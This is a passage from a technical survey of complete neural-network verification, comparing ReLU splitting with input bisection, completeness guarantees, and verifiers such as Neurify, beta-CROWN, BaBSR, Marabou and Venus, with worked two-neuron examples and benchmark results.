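ReLU splitting has a different kind of guarantee. In the appendix to the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues prove that splitting all n unstable ReLUs gives 2^n cases, none of which has relaxation error. The proof proceeds layer by layer. Each pre-activation in the first layer is an exact linear formula in the inputs. A ReLU whose case is known outputs either its pre-activation or zero, so the pre-activations in the next layer are also exact linear formulas in the inputs, and the same reasoning applies to every layer up to the output.

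This count doesn't depend on the margin or the number of inputs, but it can be very large. For the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, it is 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. A verifier finishes in practice because it closes most branches after a few splits, while the lemma only guarantees that no branch goes on forever. The lemma also requires each activation function to have finitely many linear pieces, so it doesn't apply to sigmoid or tanh.

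### A property with no margin

The two-neuron network has a maximum of exactly 2 on the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], so the property y ≤ 2 is true with a margin of zero. The three ReLU cases worked out earlier prove it, since each has a bound of 2. Bisection with the triangle relaxation never proves it.

The trouble is at the corner (1, −1). However often the verifier halves the inputs, some box still contains that corner. Suppose it is [1 − δ, 1] × [−1, −1 + δ]. There z1 = x1 + x2 ranges over [−δ, δ], so the first ReLU is unstable for every positive δ. The second is active, because z2 = x1 − x2 is at least 2 − 2δ. Using the upper line for the first ReLU and the exact formula for the second gives

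y ≤ (x1 + x2 + δ)/2 + (x1 − x2) = 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + δ/2.

At the corner this equals 2 + δ/2, which is above 2 for every δ. Splitting unevenly doesn't help, because the excess for a box with sides a and b is ab/(a + b), which is also positive. The corner (1, 1) has the same problem with the two ReLUs swapped.

Bisection gets very close to finishing but never finishes. When the verifier halves both inputs of a failing corner box, three of the four parts close and only the one at the corner stays open. Every round leaves two open boxes, each a quarter of the size of the box it came from.

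For the slightly weaker property y ≤ 2.001, the search ends after ten rounds with 58 boxes. With L = 4 and w(X) = 2, the general formula requires 8,000 pieces per input, or 64 million boxes. This number is much larger because the formula allows for loose interval bounds everywhere and assumes the whole region is cut evenly, whereas a branch-and-bound search divides only the boxes that still fail.

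Some verifiers that bisect can still finish when the margin is zero. ReluVal would finish here by using its monotonicity shortcut. On the corner box, the slope of y with respect to x1 always lies between 1 and 2, so the largest output must occur at x1 = 1, where both ReLUs are active and y is exactly 2. The endless search comes from combining bisection with a relaxation that treats each neuron separately.

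Refuting a false property raises a similar problem, because the verifier has to find an input that violates it. If the worst output violates the property by some positive amount v, testing midpoints is enough. Once L times the width of the box containing the worst input is less than v, the outputs in that box differ by less than v, so its midpoint also violates the property. But the strict property y < 2 is violated only on the edge x1 = 1, which never contains a box's midpoint. A verifier that tested only midpoints would keep halving boxes forever without proving or refuting the property. DPNeurifyFV, which tests the corner where its upper formula is largest, would find the counterexample (1, −1) at once.

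### Bounds that ignore the splits

Neurify's lemma gives an exact formula in each case, but the verifier still has to find that formula's extreme value over the inputs that belong to the case. On the same two-neuron network, consider the property y ≥ −0.5. It holds with a margin of 0.5, because a sum of two ReLUs is never negative. When both ReLUs are active, y = 2·x1. Plain bound propagation minimises this over the whole box and gets −2, at x1 = −1. No input with x1 = −1 belongs to this case, since both ReLUs can be active only when x1 is at least zero. But the verifier has no ReLU left to split, so it cannot finish the proof.

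A linear program avoids this by including the conditions z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 alongside the limits of the box. Its minimum is 0, which proves the property. Neurify's solver calls work this way. For a neuron deep in the network, the condition is only approximate at first, because Neurify has separate lower and upper formulas for the neuron's pre-activation. Once every earlier ReLU is known to be active or inactive, the two formulas coincide and the condition is exact.

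Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, achieve the same thing inside bound propagation, using the multipliers introduced earlier. For a lower bound the signs are reversed, so β-CROWN subtracts βz for each neuron in the case z ≥ 0 and adds it for each neuron in the case z ≤ 0. In the stuck case the formula becomes

2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2).

With both multipliers at zero, the minimum over the box is −2, as before. Raising only one does not improve the bound. For example, with β1 = 1 and β2 = 0, the formula is x1 − x2, whose minimum is still −2. But with both equal to 1, all the terms cancel and the bound is 0.

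In a deeper network, β-CROWN works back from the output to the inputs, rewriting its bound in terms of each earlier layer. At each layer it adds the multiplier terms for the neurons split there, so a split anywhere in the network can change the final coefficients. Once every ReLU has a known case, the remaining problem is a linear program, and by linear programming duality the best multipliers give its exact minimum. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, use this to show that their verifier, MN-BaB, is complete. They note that fixing all the ReLUs makes the relaxation exact, but the bounds are exact only if the verifier also enforces every split constraint.

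The multipliers can also eliminate cases that contain no inputs. Suppose x2 lies in [0, 1], one ReLU has pre-activation x1, and another has x1 − x2 − 0.1. The first can't be inactive while the second is active. In that impossible case, giving both neurons the same multiplier β adds

β·x1 − β·(x1 − x2 − 0.1) = β·(x2 + 0.1)

to the lower bound. This is at least 0.1β, so the bound rises without limit as β grows, and the verifier can drop the case.

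β-CROWN adjusts its multipliers with a few steps of gradient ascent, which run well on graphics processors. Wang and colleagues report that their verifier is up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with a linear solver. A few steps may stop short of the best multipliers, though. While there are still ReLUs to split, this costs only some extra cases. After the last split the verifier has to keep adjusting the multipliers or call a solver, or it may leave a true property undecided.

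*Fast and Complete* (2020) describes a verifier that splits ReLUs and computes bounds for many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. When its list of open subproblems reaches a set length, it calls a solver to solve them as linear programs, which also shows whether each subproblem contains any inputs. If a subproblem's parent is proved or empty, the verifier discards everything below the parent. The linear programs make the method complete, and the faster bounds mean that it needs few of them on easier problems.

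### Completeness up to a tolerance

A verifier that splits inputs can still be guaranteed to finish at every margin, including zero, if it may report points that are almost counterexamples. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) gives such a guarantee for its verifier, Charon. The user chooses a tolerance τ > 0, and the verifier always stops with either a proof or a point that is within τ of being a counterexample. For an image classifier, this can mean an image on which the correct label's score exceeds the highest other score by at most τ. This guarantee is usually called δ-completeness, after the letter commonly used for the tolerance.

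Bisection achieves this because every box closes by the time its width falls to τ/L, whatever the true margin is. At that width, the computed range is no wider than τ. The verifier runs the network on one point in the box and measures by how much the point satisfies the property. If the amount is τ or less, the verifier reports the point and stops. If the amount is more than τ, the whole range must be positive because it contains that amount, so the box is proved.

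With τ = 0.001, such a verifier is sure to finish on y ≤ 2, but it may do so by reporting (0.9996, 0) as a violation, even though y is 1.9992 there and the property is true. The tolerance weakens reported violations but not proofs, and a user can run the network on a reported point to see whether it is a real violation.

Charon looks for these points with a gradient-based optimiser instead of testing midpoints. The optimiser can get stuck at a point that is only locally the worst, and Anderson and colleagues note that splitting the region makes the optimiser more likely to find a true counterexample. Each input split therefore helps the search for counterexamples as well as for a proof. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues add in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) that input splitting has this guarantee for any activation function.

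### What a mixed search has to ensure

A verifier can combine the two kinds of split and its proofs stay sound, because the parts of either kind cover the subproblem they came from. But combining them doesn't guarantee that the verifier will finish. If it can choose either kind at every step, it could split an input every time, and then it would never finish on y ≤ 2.

One ReLU split at any depth is enough to prevent that. On the corner box [1 − δ, 1] × [−1, −1 + δ], only the first ReLU is unstable. If it is inactive, y = x1 − x2, and if it is active, y = 2·x1. Neither formula exceeds 2 on the box, so plain bound propagation is enough to verify both cases. A rule that compared the actual bounds after each possible split would choose the ReLU split here, because it removes the excess, while halving x1 only lowers the excess in the worse half from δ/2 to δ/3. However, most rules use quick estimates,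 and these can keep ranking input splits higher.

A simple safeguard is to allow at most K input splits in a row on any branch before the next ReLU split. If n ReLUs are unstable at the start, every ReLU on a branch is known to be active or inactive after at most n(K + 1) splits. An exact linear program, or the best β multipliers, can then decide the remaining subproblem. The mixed search therefore keeps the full guarantee of ReLU splitting, even when the margin is zero, though the limit on depth is K + 1 times as large.

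This count assumes that a stable ReLU stays stable when the box shrinks. Interval arithmetic ensures this, because the range it computes on a smaller box lies within the range on the larger one. A relaxation with new lines for each box may occasionally give a wider range on the smaller box. The verifier can prevent this by keeping the tighter of the old and new limits.

A mixed search can also rely on bisection for its guarantee. No branch needs to split the same ReLU twice, so an endless branch would contain only finitely many ReLU splits and endlessly many input splits. As long as those shrink every input, the tolerance argument still applies. Bisection can even free a search that is stuck because its bounds ignore the split constraints. In the case of y ≥ −0.5 with both ReLUs active, six boxes are enough:

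- For x1 in [0, 1], the bound 2·x1 is at least 0.
- For x1 in [−0.25, 0], it is at least −0.5, just enough for the proof.
- For x1 in [−0.5, −0.25] and in [−1, −0.5], the verifier also halves x2. In each of the four resulting boxes, one of the two pre-activations is always negative, which contradicts the case, so all four are empty.

Charon combines both kinds of splitting. Its outer loop splits inputs, but its analysis of a single box may also divide at a ReLU's zero, up to a fixed number of pieces set by a learned policy. Anderson and colleagues give an example of a small network whose property they can't prove by enclosing a layer's possible values in a single zonotope, a type of symmetric polytope. Dividing the zonotope in two at one ReLU's zero is enough to prove it. These inner splits tighten the bounds, but the guarantee of finishing comes from the outer loop. In their experiments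 on image classifiers, Charon solved 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal. That result doesn't isolate the effect of the inner splits, since Charon also had a better search for counterexamples and a learned rule for dividing the inputs.

### Rounding

All these guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but ReluVal and Neurify use 32-bit floating-point numbers, and rounding errors could let a verifier "prove" something false. Wang and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002. If the computer rounds both limits to zero and the next layer multiplies by 1,000, the computed range is still [0, 0], while the correct range is [0.00001, 0.00002].

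Outward rounding prevents false proofs by making every range slightly wider, but this extra width does not go to zero as the boxes shrink. Eventually, halving the boxes no longer tightens the bound, and a property whose margin is smaller than the rounding allowance remains unproved. ReLU splitting has the same limit, because a case whose exact bound is 2 may still have a computed bound slightly above 2 when no ReLUs are left to split. A verifier that rounds outward is therefore complete only up to the precision of its arithmetic, unless it rechecks such cases with exact fractions.

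## Bunel and colleagues: both splits in one framework

A proof that a search will finish gives little idea of how long it will take, so choosing between the two kinds of split requires experiments. The tests of Reluplex, ReluVal and Neurify mostly changed several parts of a verifier at once. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues tried to change one part at a time, including the kind of split. Their 2020 paper added tests on much larger networks and a new rule for choosing which ReLUs to split.

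### One loop with replaceable parts

Bunel and colleagues describe earlier verifiers as forms of branch and bound that differ in how they pick, split and bound subproblems. For instance, Reluplex and Planet both split ReLUs but bound the subproblems differently. Planet uses the triangle relaxation, while Reluplex replaces the triangle's sloping upper line with the flat limit a ≤ u, which is looser.

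In the reviews of the first paper, which NeurIPS (2018) published, one reviewer disagreed that Reluplex fitted this description, pointing out that it keeps a value for every variable and repairs violated conditions step by step, much as a local search does. Bunel and colleagues count these repairs as its way of looking for counterexamples. The disagreement doesn't matter for their own verifiers, which all share one Python program, the same linear solver (Gurobi) and the triangle relaxation, and take the subproblem with the lowest bound first. Bunel and colleagues describe the differences between them as follows.

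| Verifier | Splits | Which one | How it computes l and u inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaB | inputs | the widest | linear programs |
| BaBSB | inputs | the one with the best estimated bound | linear programs |
| reluBaB | ReLUs | the first unstable one, in the earliest layer that has any | linear programs |
| BaBSR | ReLUs | the one with the highest score | fast formulas |
| BaBSRL | ReLUs | the one with the highest score | linear programs for one layer, fast formulas elsewhere |

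The last column matters because l and u determine the size of each triangle. Linear programs give tighter limits than the fast formulas, but the verifier has to solve two of them per neuron for every subproblem.

BaB and reluBaB are the most useful pair to compare because they compute their bounds in the same way and choose what to split by equally crude rules, so a difference between their results comes from the kind of split. BaB and BaBSB differ only in which input they halve. BaBSR and BaBSB differ in nearly everything, including how they look for counterexamples. BaBSB samples random points, while BaBSR runs the network on the solution of its linear program.

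### Estimating which input to halve

BaBSB tries out each input before it commits to one. For input i, it forms the two half-boxes and estimates a lower bound on the output over each, f_i0 and f_i1. It then halves the input

i* = argmax_i min(f_i0, f_i1),

the one whose worse half has the best bound. The estimates come from a fast formula that Wong and Kolter devised for robust optimisation, which encloses each unstable ReLU between the same two parallel lines that Neurify uses. BaBSB only needs the estimates for ranking. Once it has chosen an input, it computes the actual bounds with the linear solver.

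Scoring each split by its worse half can hide a difference between inputs. Consider the earlier network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) and the property y ≤ 2.5, with f = 2.5 − y. Halving x1 gives lower bounds on f of 7/6 and −1/6, which proves one half. Halving x2 gives −1/6 for both halves, so neither is proved. The scores for x1 and x2 are still both −1/6. Bunel and colleagues mention the larger of the two bounds as an alternative criterion, which would correctly favour x1 here.

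The rule needs at least two backward passes through the network for each input, one for each half-box. Each split therefore takes at least 10 passes for an ACAS Xu network and 1,568 for an MNIST classifier.

### Scoring every ReLU in one pass

BaBSR applies the same fast formula to ReLUs. Testing each unstable ReLU the way BaBSB tests inputs would take up to two passes per ReLU, which is impractical when there are thousands. BaBSR therefore estimates only the part of the change that comes from the ReLU itself.

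Suppose a ReLU has pre-activation limits l and u, and let b be the constant term in its pre-activation. Write r for u/(u − l), the slope of its two lines. The backward pass gives each ReLU a number v, which is minus the coefficient of that ReLU's output in the linear formula for the network's output. The ReLU then contributes two terms of its own to the lower bound:

- −r·v·b, from the constant b
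- (ul/(u − l))·max(v, 0), a penalty for the relaxation, which is never positive

If the ReLU is inactive, the first term disappears, and the bound changes by r·v·b. If it is active, the slope becomes 1 and the first term becomes −v·b, a change of (r − 1)·v·b. The penalty disappears in both cases. BaBSR combines the worse of the two changes with the removed penalty:

s = | min(r·v·b, (r − 1)·v·b) − (ul/(u − l))·max(v, 0) |.

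A single backward pass produces v for all the ReLUs, so every quantity in the formula is then available. Scoring each ReLU takes only a few more multiplications, however many inputs the network has.

A small example shows both what the score captures and what it misses. Let x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], let

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1),

and let the property be y ≤ 3.5. The true maximum is 3, but the relaxed bound is 4. The first ReLU has the range [−2, 2] and no constant term, so its score is 1. The second has the range [−1, 3] and b = 1. Its removed penalty is 0.75 and its worse bias change is −0.25, which makes a score of 0.5. BaBSR splits the first ReLU. This lowers the bounds to 3 and 3.5, just enough for a proof, whereas splitting the second would have left the bound in its active case at 4. So the ranking is right, although the real improvements are 0.5 and 0 where the scores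 are 1 and 0.5. The score is too optimistic because it ignores how a split changes the coefficients further back in the network, in this case those of the inputs.

The absolute value is harder to defend. Since r lies between 0 and 1, the two bias changes have opposite signs, and the smaller one is never positive. When v is negative, there is no penalty to remove, so the score is only a predicted loss with its sign reversed.

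Bunel and colleagues also found that the scores are sometimes unreliable. Splitting ReLUs in a convolutional layer whose weights are mostly zero often improved the bound little, so BaBSR avoids the sparsest layer until the scores elsewhere are small. If all the scores are close to zero, BaBSR ignores them and picks a ReLU at random, preferring layers other than the sparsest.

BaBSR takes less computation than BaBSB, but ReLU rules don't always take less than input rules. DPNeurifyFV, for example, later scored inputs using coefficients from formulas it had already computed.

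### Five inputs

The ACAS Xu test gave each verifier a single processor core and up to two hours for each of 188 properties. Reluplex, the best of the earlier tools, solved 149 properties (79.26 per cent) within that limit. BaBSB solved 185 (98.40 per cent) within one hour, and it matched Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time.

Input splitting itself contributed little to this. BaB and reluBaB performed almost equally well, and in 2017 Bunel and colleagues concluded that splitting inputs instead of ReLUs made little difference. In their view, it did allow them to use the fast formula for choosing a split, since halving a box leaves another box. On a subset of 20 properties, BaBSB, which uses that formula, examined about a tenth as many subproblems as BaB.

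Recomputing l and u after each split mattered too. ReluBaB did much better than Planet, although both split ReLUs and both use the triangle relaxation. Planet builds its relaxation once, while reluBaB rebuilds it for every subproblem, which takes an average of 1.69 seconds compared with Planet's 0.0015. ReluBaB was therefore about a thousand times slower per subproblem and still came out ahead. (The two programs also use different linear solvers, and Gurobi is potentially faster than the one in Planet, so the gap is not purely a matter of bounds.)

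The kind of split mattered more on a second small test, CollisionDetection, which uses a shallow network with six inputs to predict whether two vehicles will collide. Most solvers, including BaB, settled its 500 properties in about ten seconds, but ReluBaB took much longer. So halving the widest input, as BaB does, was clearly better here than splitting the first unstable ReLU.

Bunel and colleagues left BaBSR out of both tests because tight limits are practical to compute on small networks and its looser limits would have put it at a disadvantage. The 2020 paper therefore never compares a well-chosen ReLU split with a well-chosen input split on ACAS Xu.

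### From 5 inputs to 784

To study the effect of the number of inputs directly, Bunel and colleagues built a set of 27 problems named PCAMNIST. Its networks classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Their inputs are the first k principal components of the image, the k combinations of pixels along which the digits vary most, rather than the pixels themselves. The base network has 10 inputs and four layers of 25 hidden neurons, and each of the other problems changes one thing about it. In one series, k is 5, 10, 25, 100, 500 and 784.

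The problems became harder as the number of inputs grew, and the running times of almost all the methods followed similar curves. Adding inputs seems to have slowed the ReLU splitters as well as the verifiers that bisect the box, even though the hidden layers stayed the same size. Bunel and colleagues take the similar curves as a sign that hard properties are hard for every solver. In the 2017 tests, no method solved more than half of PCAMNIST.

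The series is weak evidence because it has only six problems, each on a separately trained network, and the networks differ in more than their inputs. Accuracy on test images rises from 87.3 per cent with 5 inputs to 98.64 per cent with 784. Still, PCAMNIST shows no clear point at which one kind of split overtakes the other. The margin had a clearer effect, with properties near the boundary much harder than those that were true or false by a wide margin, which were easy.

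### The robust MNIST networks

The reviewers of the 2017 paper had asked for larger networks and more ways of choosing splits. The experiments in the 2020 paper use two convolutional MNIST classifiers built on a network trained with Wong and Kolter's method to resist small changes to its images. Both have 784 inputs, and one has 1,226 ReLUs and the other 4,804. Bunel and colleagues checked 1,200 robustness properties on the smaller network and 1,000 on the larger, with a limit of one hour per property.

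They used a benchmark called MIPplanet to decide which verifiers were worth running on the full set. MIPplanet hands the whole problem to Gurobi as a mixed integer program, in which a variable that can only be 0 or 1 stands for the case of each ReLU. Gurobi branches on these variables, so MIPplanet also works by dividing ReLU cases. The other verifiers had 100 seconds for each property that MIPplanet could solve in that time:

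- Reluplex, Planet, Neurify and reluBaB, which all split ReLUs, solved none of them.
- BaBSB solved some, but did much worse than MIPplanet.
- BaBSR did better than MIPplanet.
- ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich that also solves mixed integer programs in its complete mode, did about as well as MIPplanet.

Only BaBSR, ERAN and MIPplanet went on to the full test, so all the verifiers compared there split ReLU cases in some form. On the larger network, BaBSR was well ahead of MIPplanet throughout. On the smaller network, BaBSR was faster on easy properties, but its lead shrank as the properties got harder, and MIPplanet did slightly better on the hardest.

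Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores become unreliable after many splits. A linear program takes 0.17 seconds on the smaller network, so the verifier can solve about 21,000 in an hour. On the larger network, each takes more than two seconds, so it can solve fewer than 1,800, and the search may end before the scores become unreliable. If so, BaBSR does better on the larger network partly because of the time limit.

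### How much this says about the kind of split

Later papers state these results more strongly. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, cite them as showing that ReLU splits are more effective on large networks and that input splits are better only on small networks with few inputs. Ferrari and colleagues call ReLU splitting "far more efficient" and consider only that method. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* also states that ReLU splitting performs better. All three cite Bunel and colleagues as support.

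BaBSR beat BaBSB on the MNIST networks, but the two methods differ in how long they take to compute the limits inside the network as well as in how they split. BaBSB computes these limits with linear programs. Even the smaller network has 442 ReLUs after the first layer, which means up to 884 programs for every subproblem. These programs are smaller than the final one, which takes 0.17 seconds, but if each took only a tenth of that time, a single subproblem would use up 15 of the 100 seconds. ReluBaB has the same slow step, and it solved nothing. Bunel and colleagues attribute that failure to the slow limits, which could also account for much of BaBSB's poor result. Running BaBSB with BaBSR's fast limits would have shown whether they do, but the paper has no such experiment.

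The cleaner pair, BaB and reluBaB, gives a mixed picture.

| Test | Inputs | BaB (inputs) compared with reluBaB (ReLUs) |
|---|---|---|
| CollisionDetection | 6 | BaB much faster |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | little difference |
| TwinStream | 5 to 25 | reluBaB better |
| Robust MNIST | 784 | reluBaB solved none in the 100-second test; no result reported for BaB |

TwinStream, an artificial set of 81 small problems, shows that input splitting isn't always better for small networks. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller network, subtracts one copy's output from the other's, and adds a positive constant, so the output always equals that constant. The relaxation treats the copies separately, so it doesn't account for the cancellation.

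Here BaB and BaBSB performed worst, despite the small number of inputs, probably because of how the networks are constructed. Each ReLU in the first layer has exactly the same pre-activation as another, so fixing the case of one also fixes the other, as long as the solver uses the split's condition. Halving an input's range only shrinks the errors of the two ReLUs. BaBSR also struggled, since its score is calculated as if splitting one ReLU left the others unchanged. BaBSRL did better by using linear programs on one layer, and MIPplanet did best. However, the weights are random, and Bunel and colleagues warn that such networks may not resemble real ones.

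So the 2020 paper's evidence for ReLU splits on image networks is weaker than the citations suggest. The Neurify ablation is more direct evidence, because it changed the splitting method but kept the new relaxation. The 2020 paper does show that a ReLU splitter needs a good rule for choosing which ReLU to split, and bounds it can compute quickly enough. Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and reluBaB split a ReLU the same way as BaBSR, and none of them solved even the easy MNIST properties within the time limit.

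Lu and Kumar isolated the effect of the choice of split by keeping BaBSR's bounds and replacing only its score with a learned one. They trained a graph neural network, which takes the network under test as its input, to imitate strong branching, a rule that tries every candidate split and measures the real improvement. Such a network can score inputs too, but they tested only ReLU splits. On 467 easier properties of a convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the average number of branches fell from 579 to 286 and the time from 545 seconds to 273. On the hardest properties, the share that ran out of time fell from 41 to 22 per cent. Both methods split only ReLUs, so these gains came from choosing different ones.

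None of these running times is competitive any more. Bunel and colleagues identified the linear programs as the main bottleneck and suggested using graphics processors to get tighter limits quickly. Wang and colleagues' β-CROWN does the bounding on such processors. On three CIFAR-10 networks, it was far faster than BaBSR and MIPplanet and solved more than 90 per cent of the properties within ten seconds. β-CROWN can use either BaBSR's scoring rule or a newer one called FSB. FSB was faster, but even with BaBSR's rule β-CROWN outperformed every earlier verifier in the comparison.

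## Marabou and Venus: cutting the input first, then solving for the remaining ReLUs

Most of the verifiers that Bunel and colleagues compared use one kind of split throughout, but Marabou and Venus can use both. They first cut the input box into smaller boxes, so that each has fewer unstable ReLUs, and then give each box to a complete solver that branches on ReLUs. This works well on networks with few inputs, but on image networks Marabou solved fewer problems with the cuts than without them.

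### How an input cut fixes ReLUs

Because a smaller box narrows ranges throughout the network, one cut can fix many ReLUs at once. In the network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), both ReLUs are unstable on the full box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. On the smaller box [0.5, 1] × [−0.5, 0.5], x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range over [0, 1.5]. Both ReLUs are therefore active, y is exactly 2·x1, and no case split remains. (Bisection reaches this region as two boxes, one on each side of x2 = 0.)

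If the ranges are exact, a ReLU stays unstable only in boxes that its boundary (the set of points where its pre-activation is zero) passes through. In this network the two boundaries are the diagonals of the square. If a verifier cuts the square into an 8 by 8 grid of equal boxes, the diagonals pass through 16 of the 64 boxes. Each of those 16 has one unstable ReLU, and the other 48 have none.

Cutting the input first is still inefficient in such a small network, because the 64 boxes contain 80 cases in all, while splitting both ReLUs on the uncut square gives at most four. Cuts save work only if each one fixes enough ReLUs. Halving a box produces two boxes, so if the cut fixes k of the n unstable ReLUs in each half, the maximum number of cases goes from 2^n to 2^(n−k+1). The maximum stays the same at k = 1 and falls by a factor of 512 at k = 10. A ReLU split always fixes at least the ReLU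 it splits, so by this count it never increases the maximum. These are worst-case numbers, and a good search closes most branches early, but they explain much of what happened in the experiments.

With hundreds of inputs, k is usually zero. Suppose that a tenth of a first-layer neuron's range lies below zero and that all its inputs count equally. With five inputs, halving one is enough to make the ReLU active in one of the two halves. With 784, it takes 157 halvings, all in the right direction. (Input splits also help in preimage computation by narrowing neurons' ranges, as they do here.)

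### Marabou's growing time limits

Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. Wu and colleagues describe its parallel search, split-and-conquer, which works as follows:

1. Cut the problem into N0 parts and put them in a queue, each with a time limit T0.
2. Take a part from the queue and run the inner solver on it until the solver finishes or reaches the limit.
3. If the solver finds a counterexample, stop. If it proves the property on that part, discard the part.
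4. If time runs out, cut the part into N smaller ones and put them in the queue with a limit F times as long.

The property holds if the queue becomes empty. In the experiments, N0 was the number of processor cores, N was 4 and F was 1.5. T0 in seconds was a tenth of the number of ReLUs in the network, or about 30 seconds for an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs.

The inner solver is the Reluplex procedure, which splits ReLUs and is complete. Because the time limit keeps growing, it eventually exceeds the time the inner solver needs for any part. Marabou is therefore guaranteed to finish, unlike bisection. For example, split-and-conquer would finish on the zero-margin property y ≤ 2, on which bisection with the triangle relaxation runs forever.

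Each call that runs out of time is wasted work. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a true property and with N no larger than N0, fewer than one call in N fails this way. When N and N0 are equal, this follows because the calls form a tree in which every failed call has N children, so t failed calls imply N·t + 1 calls in total. With N = 4, for example, fewer than a quarter of the calls fail. The bound doesn't apply to running time, because a failed call always uses its whole time limit while a successful one may finish at once.

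The cuts in steps 1 and 4 can be of either kind. For input-based partitioning, the obvious rule is to halve the widest input range. An older rule samples the network repeatedly, which takes a lot of time. Wu and colleagues found that both rules work reasonably well on networks with few inputs.

ReLU-based partitioning needs a better rule, because many possible splits leave a part that is as hard as the original problem, or harder. Wu and colleagues look for splits whose two parts are about equally hard. If one split gives parts that take 10 and 300 seconds and another gives parts that take 150 and 160, the total work is the same, but two parallel workers finish the second pair in 160 seconds and need 300 for the first. Their estimate of balance is the ReLU's polarity,

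p = (l + u)/(u − l),

which lies between −1 and 1. A ReLU with range [−1, 1] has polarity 0. One with range [−0.5, 2] has polarity 0.6, and its inactive case is probably much easier than its active one. Marabou splits the ReLU whose polarity is closest to 0 among the first 5 per cent of the unfixed ReLUs. It prefers early layers because a change there can tighten the ranges of more neurons further on.

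Marabou can also remove badly balanced ReLUs before the search starts. It assumes that a ReLU is in the case with the smaller range and gives the solver two seconds to refute this. If the solver succeeds, the ReLU must be in the other case in any counterexample, so Marabou fixes it there. It repeats this until it can fix no more ReLUs, a procedure Wu and colleagues call iterative propagation.

### Marabou's results by number of inputs

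Wu and colleagues ran both kinds of partitioning with eight cores and a one-hour limit per problem. Their baseline was the inner solver alone on one core. Besides ACAS Xu and MNIST, they used two TaxiNet networks, which estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. The table counts proofs and counterexamples together.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Problems | No partitioning, 1 core | Input-based, 8 cores | ReLU-based, 8 cores |
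|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 |
| TaxiNet, smaller images | 128 | 100 | 80 | 70 | 81 |
| TaxiNet, larger images | 2,048 | 100 | 95 | 74 | 100 |
| MNIST, three networks | 784 | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 |

On ACAS Xu, Marabou solved slightly more problems with input cuts than with ReLU cuts. The whole difference comes from one property, about distant and slower intruders, which Marabou proved for 42 networks with input cuts and 37 with ReLU cuts. On the other three properties, both versions solved the same number of problems.

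On the image networks, input cuts were worse than no cuts, even with eight times as many cores. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the inner solver needs ten minutes for a proof on the smallest MNIST network, which has 100 ReLUs, and just as long for each part after the box is cut. The time limit starts at about 10 seconds and passes ten minutes only after eleven further rounds of cutting. By then there would be 8 × 4^11 parts, or about 34 million.

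With input cuts, Marabou did worse than the baseline only on proofs. It proved 78 MNIST properties, compared with the baseline's 140, but found 19 counterexamples, compared with 11. A counterexample in any one part of the input is enough to disprove a property, so the search can benefit from starting in several places even if the cuts fix no ReLUs.

Wu and colleagues then combined the results, taking input cuts for ACAS Xu and ReLU cuts for the image networks, for a total of 559 solved problems out of 680. The total rose to 574 when they added iterative propagation and a rule that searches the wider case of each ReLU first. Neurify solved 533. The hybrid by Wu and colleagues uses one kind of cut for a whole benchmark and doesn't reconsider it during the search. Marabou now makes the choice with a default rule.

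ACAS Xu problems also benefit from far more than eight cores. Wu and colleagues ran five of the hardest true properties on a cloud service, using input cuts and up to 1,000 workers. The running time fell steadily up to more than a hundred workers and levelled off only when it reached a few minutes.

### When Venus stops cutting

Marabou classes a part as too hard when it runs out of time on it. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) describes how Venus instead estimates, before any solver runs, whether another cut is worth making. Venus bases this estimate on the stability ratio, s, which is the number of stable ReLUs divided by the total number of ReLUs.

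To choose an input, Venus halves each one in turn, computes s for both halves, and keeps the cut with the highest average. It then scores the box before and after the cut. For a box p at depth d in the tree of cuts, where the original box P has depth 1, the score is

score(p, d) = (s(p) − s(P)) / d^(1/m).

The numerator is the gain in stability since the start, and the denominator is a penalty for depth, controlled by the parameter m. Venus makes the cut only if the average score of the two halves, at depth d + 1, is higher than the score of p. Botoeva and colleagues set m to 20 for ACAS Xu, to encourage cutting, and to 4 for image networks, to discourage it.

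Suppose 30 per cent of the ReLUs are stable on the original box and 40 per cent on a box at depth 2. With m = 20, Venus cuts this box if an average of more than about 40.2 per cent of the ReLUs would be stable on its halves. With m = 4, the threshold is about 41.1 per cent.

The test uses relative gains, so a long series of small, equal gains passes it at every depth. That may be why Venus also stops cutting once the stability ratio exceeds a fixed threshold, regardless of the scores. The threshold was 0.7 for ACAS Xu, which leaves at most about 90 of the 300 ReLUs for the solver, and 0.4 for the image networks.

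The stability ratio also doesn't reflect progress unless a ReLU becomes fixed. On the two-neuron network, halving either input of the full box leaves both ReLUs unstable in both halves, so s stays at zero. Venus would therefore make no cut, even though halving x1 is the first step of the three-box proof of y ≤ 2.5.

### What remains for the mixed-integer solver

When Venus stops cutting a box, it gives the remaining problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), as MIPplanet does with the whole problem. Each unstable ReLU, with pre-activation z in [l, u] and output a, gets a 0-or-1 variable δ and four conditions:

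- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u·δ
- a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

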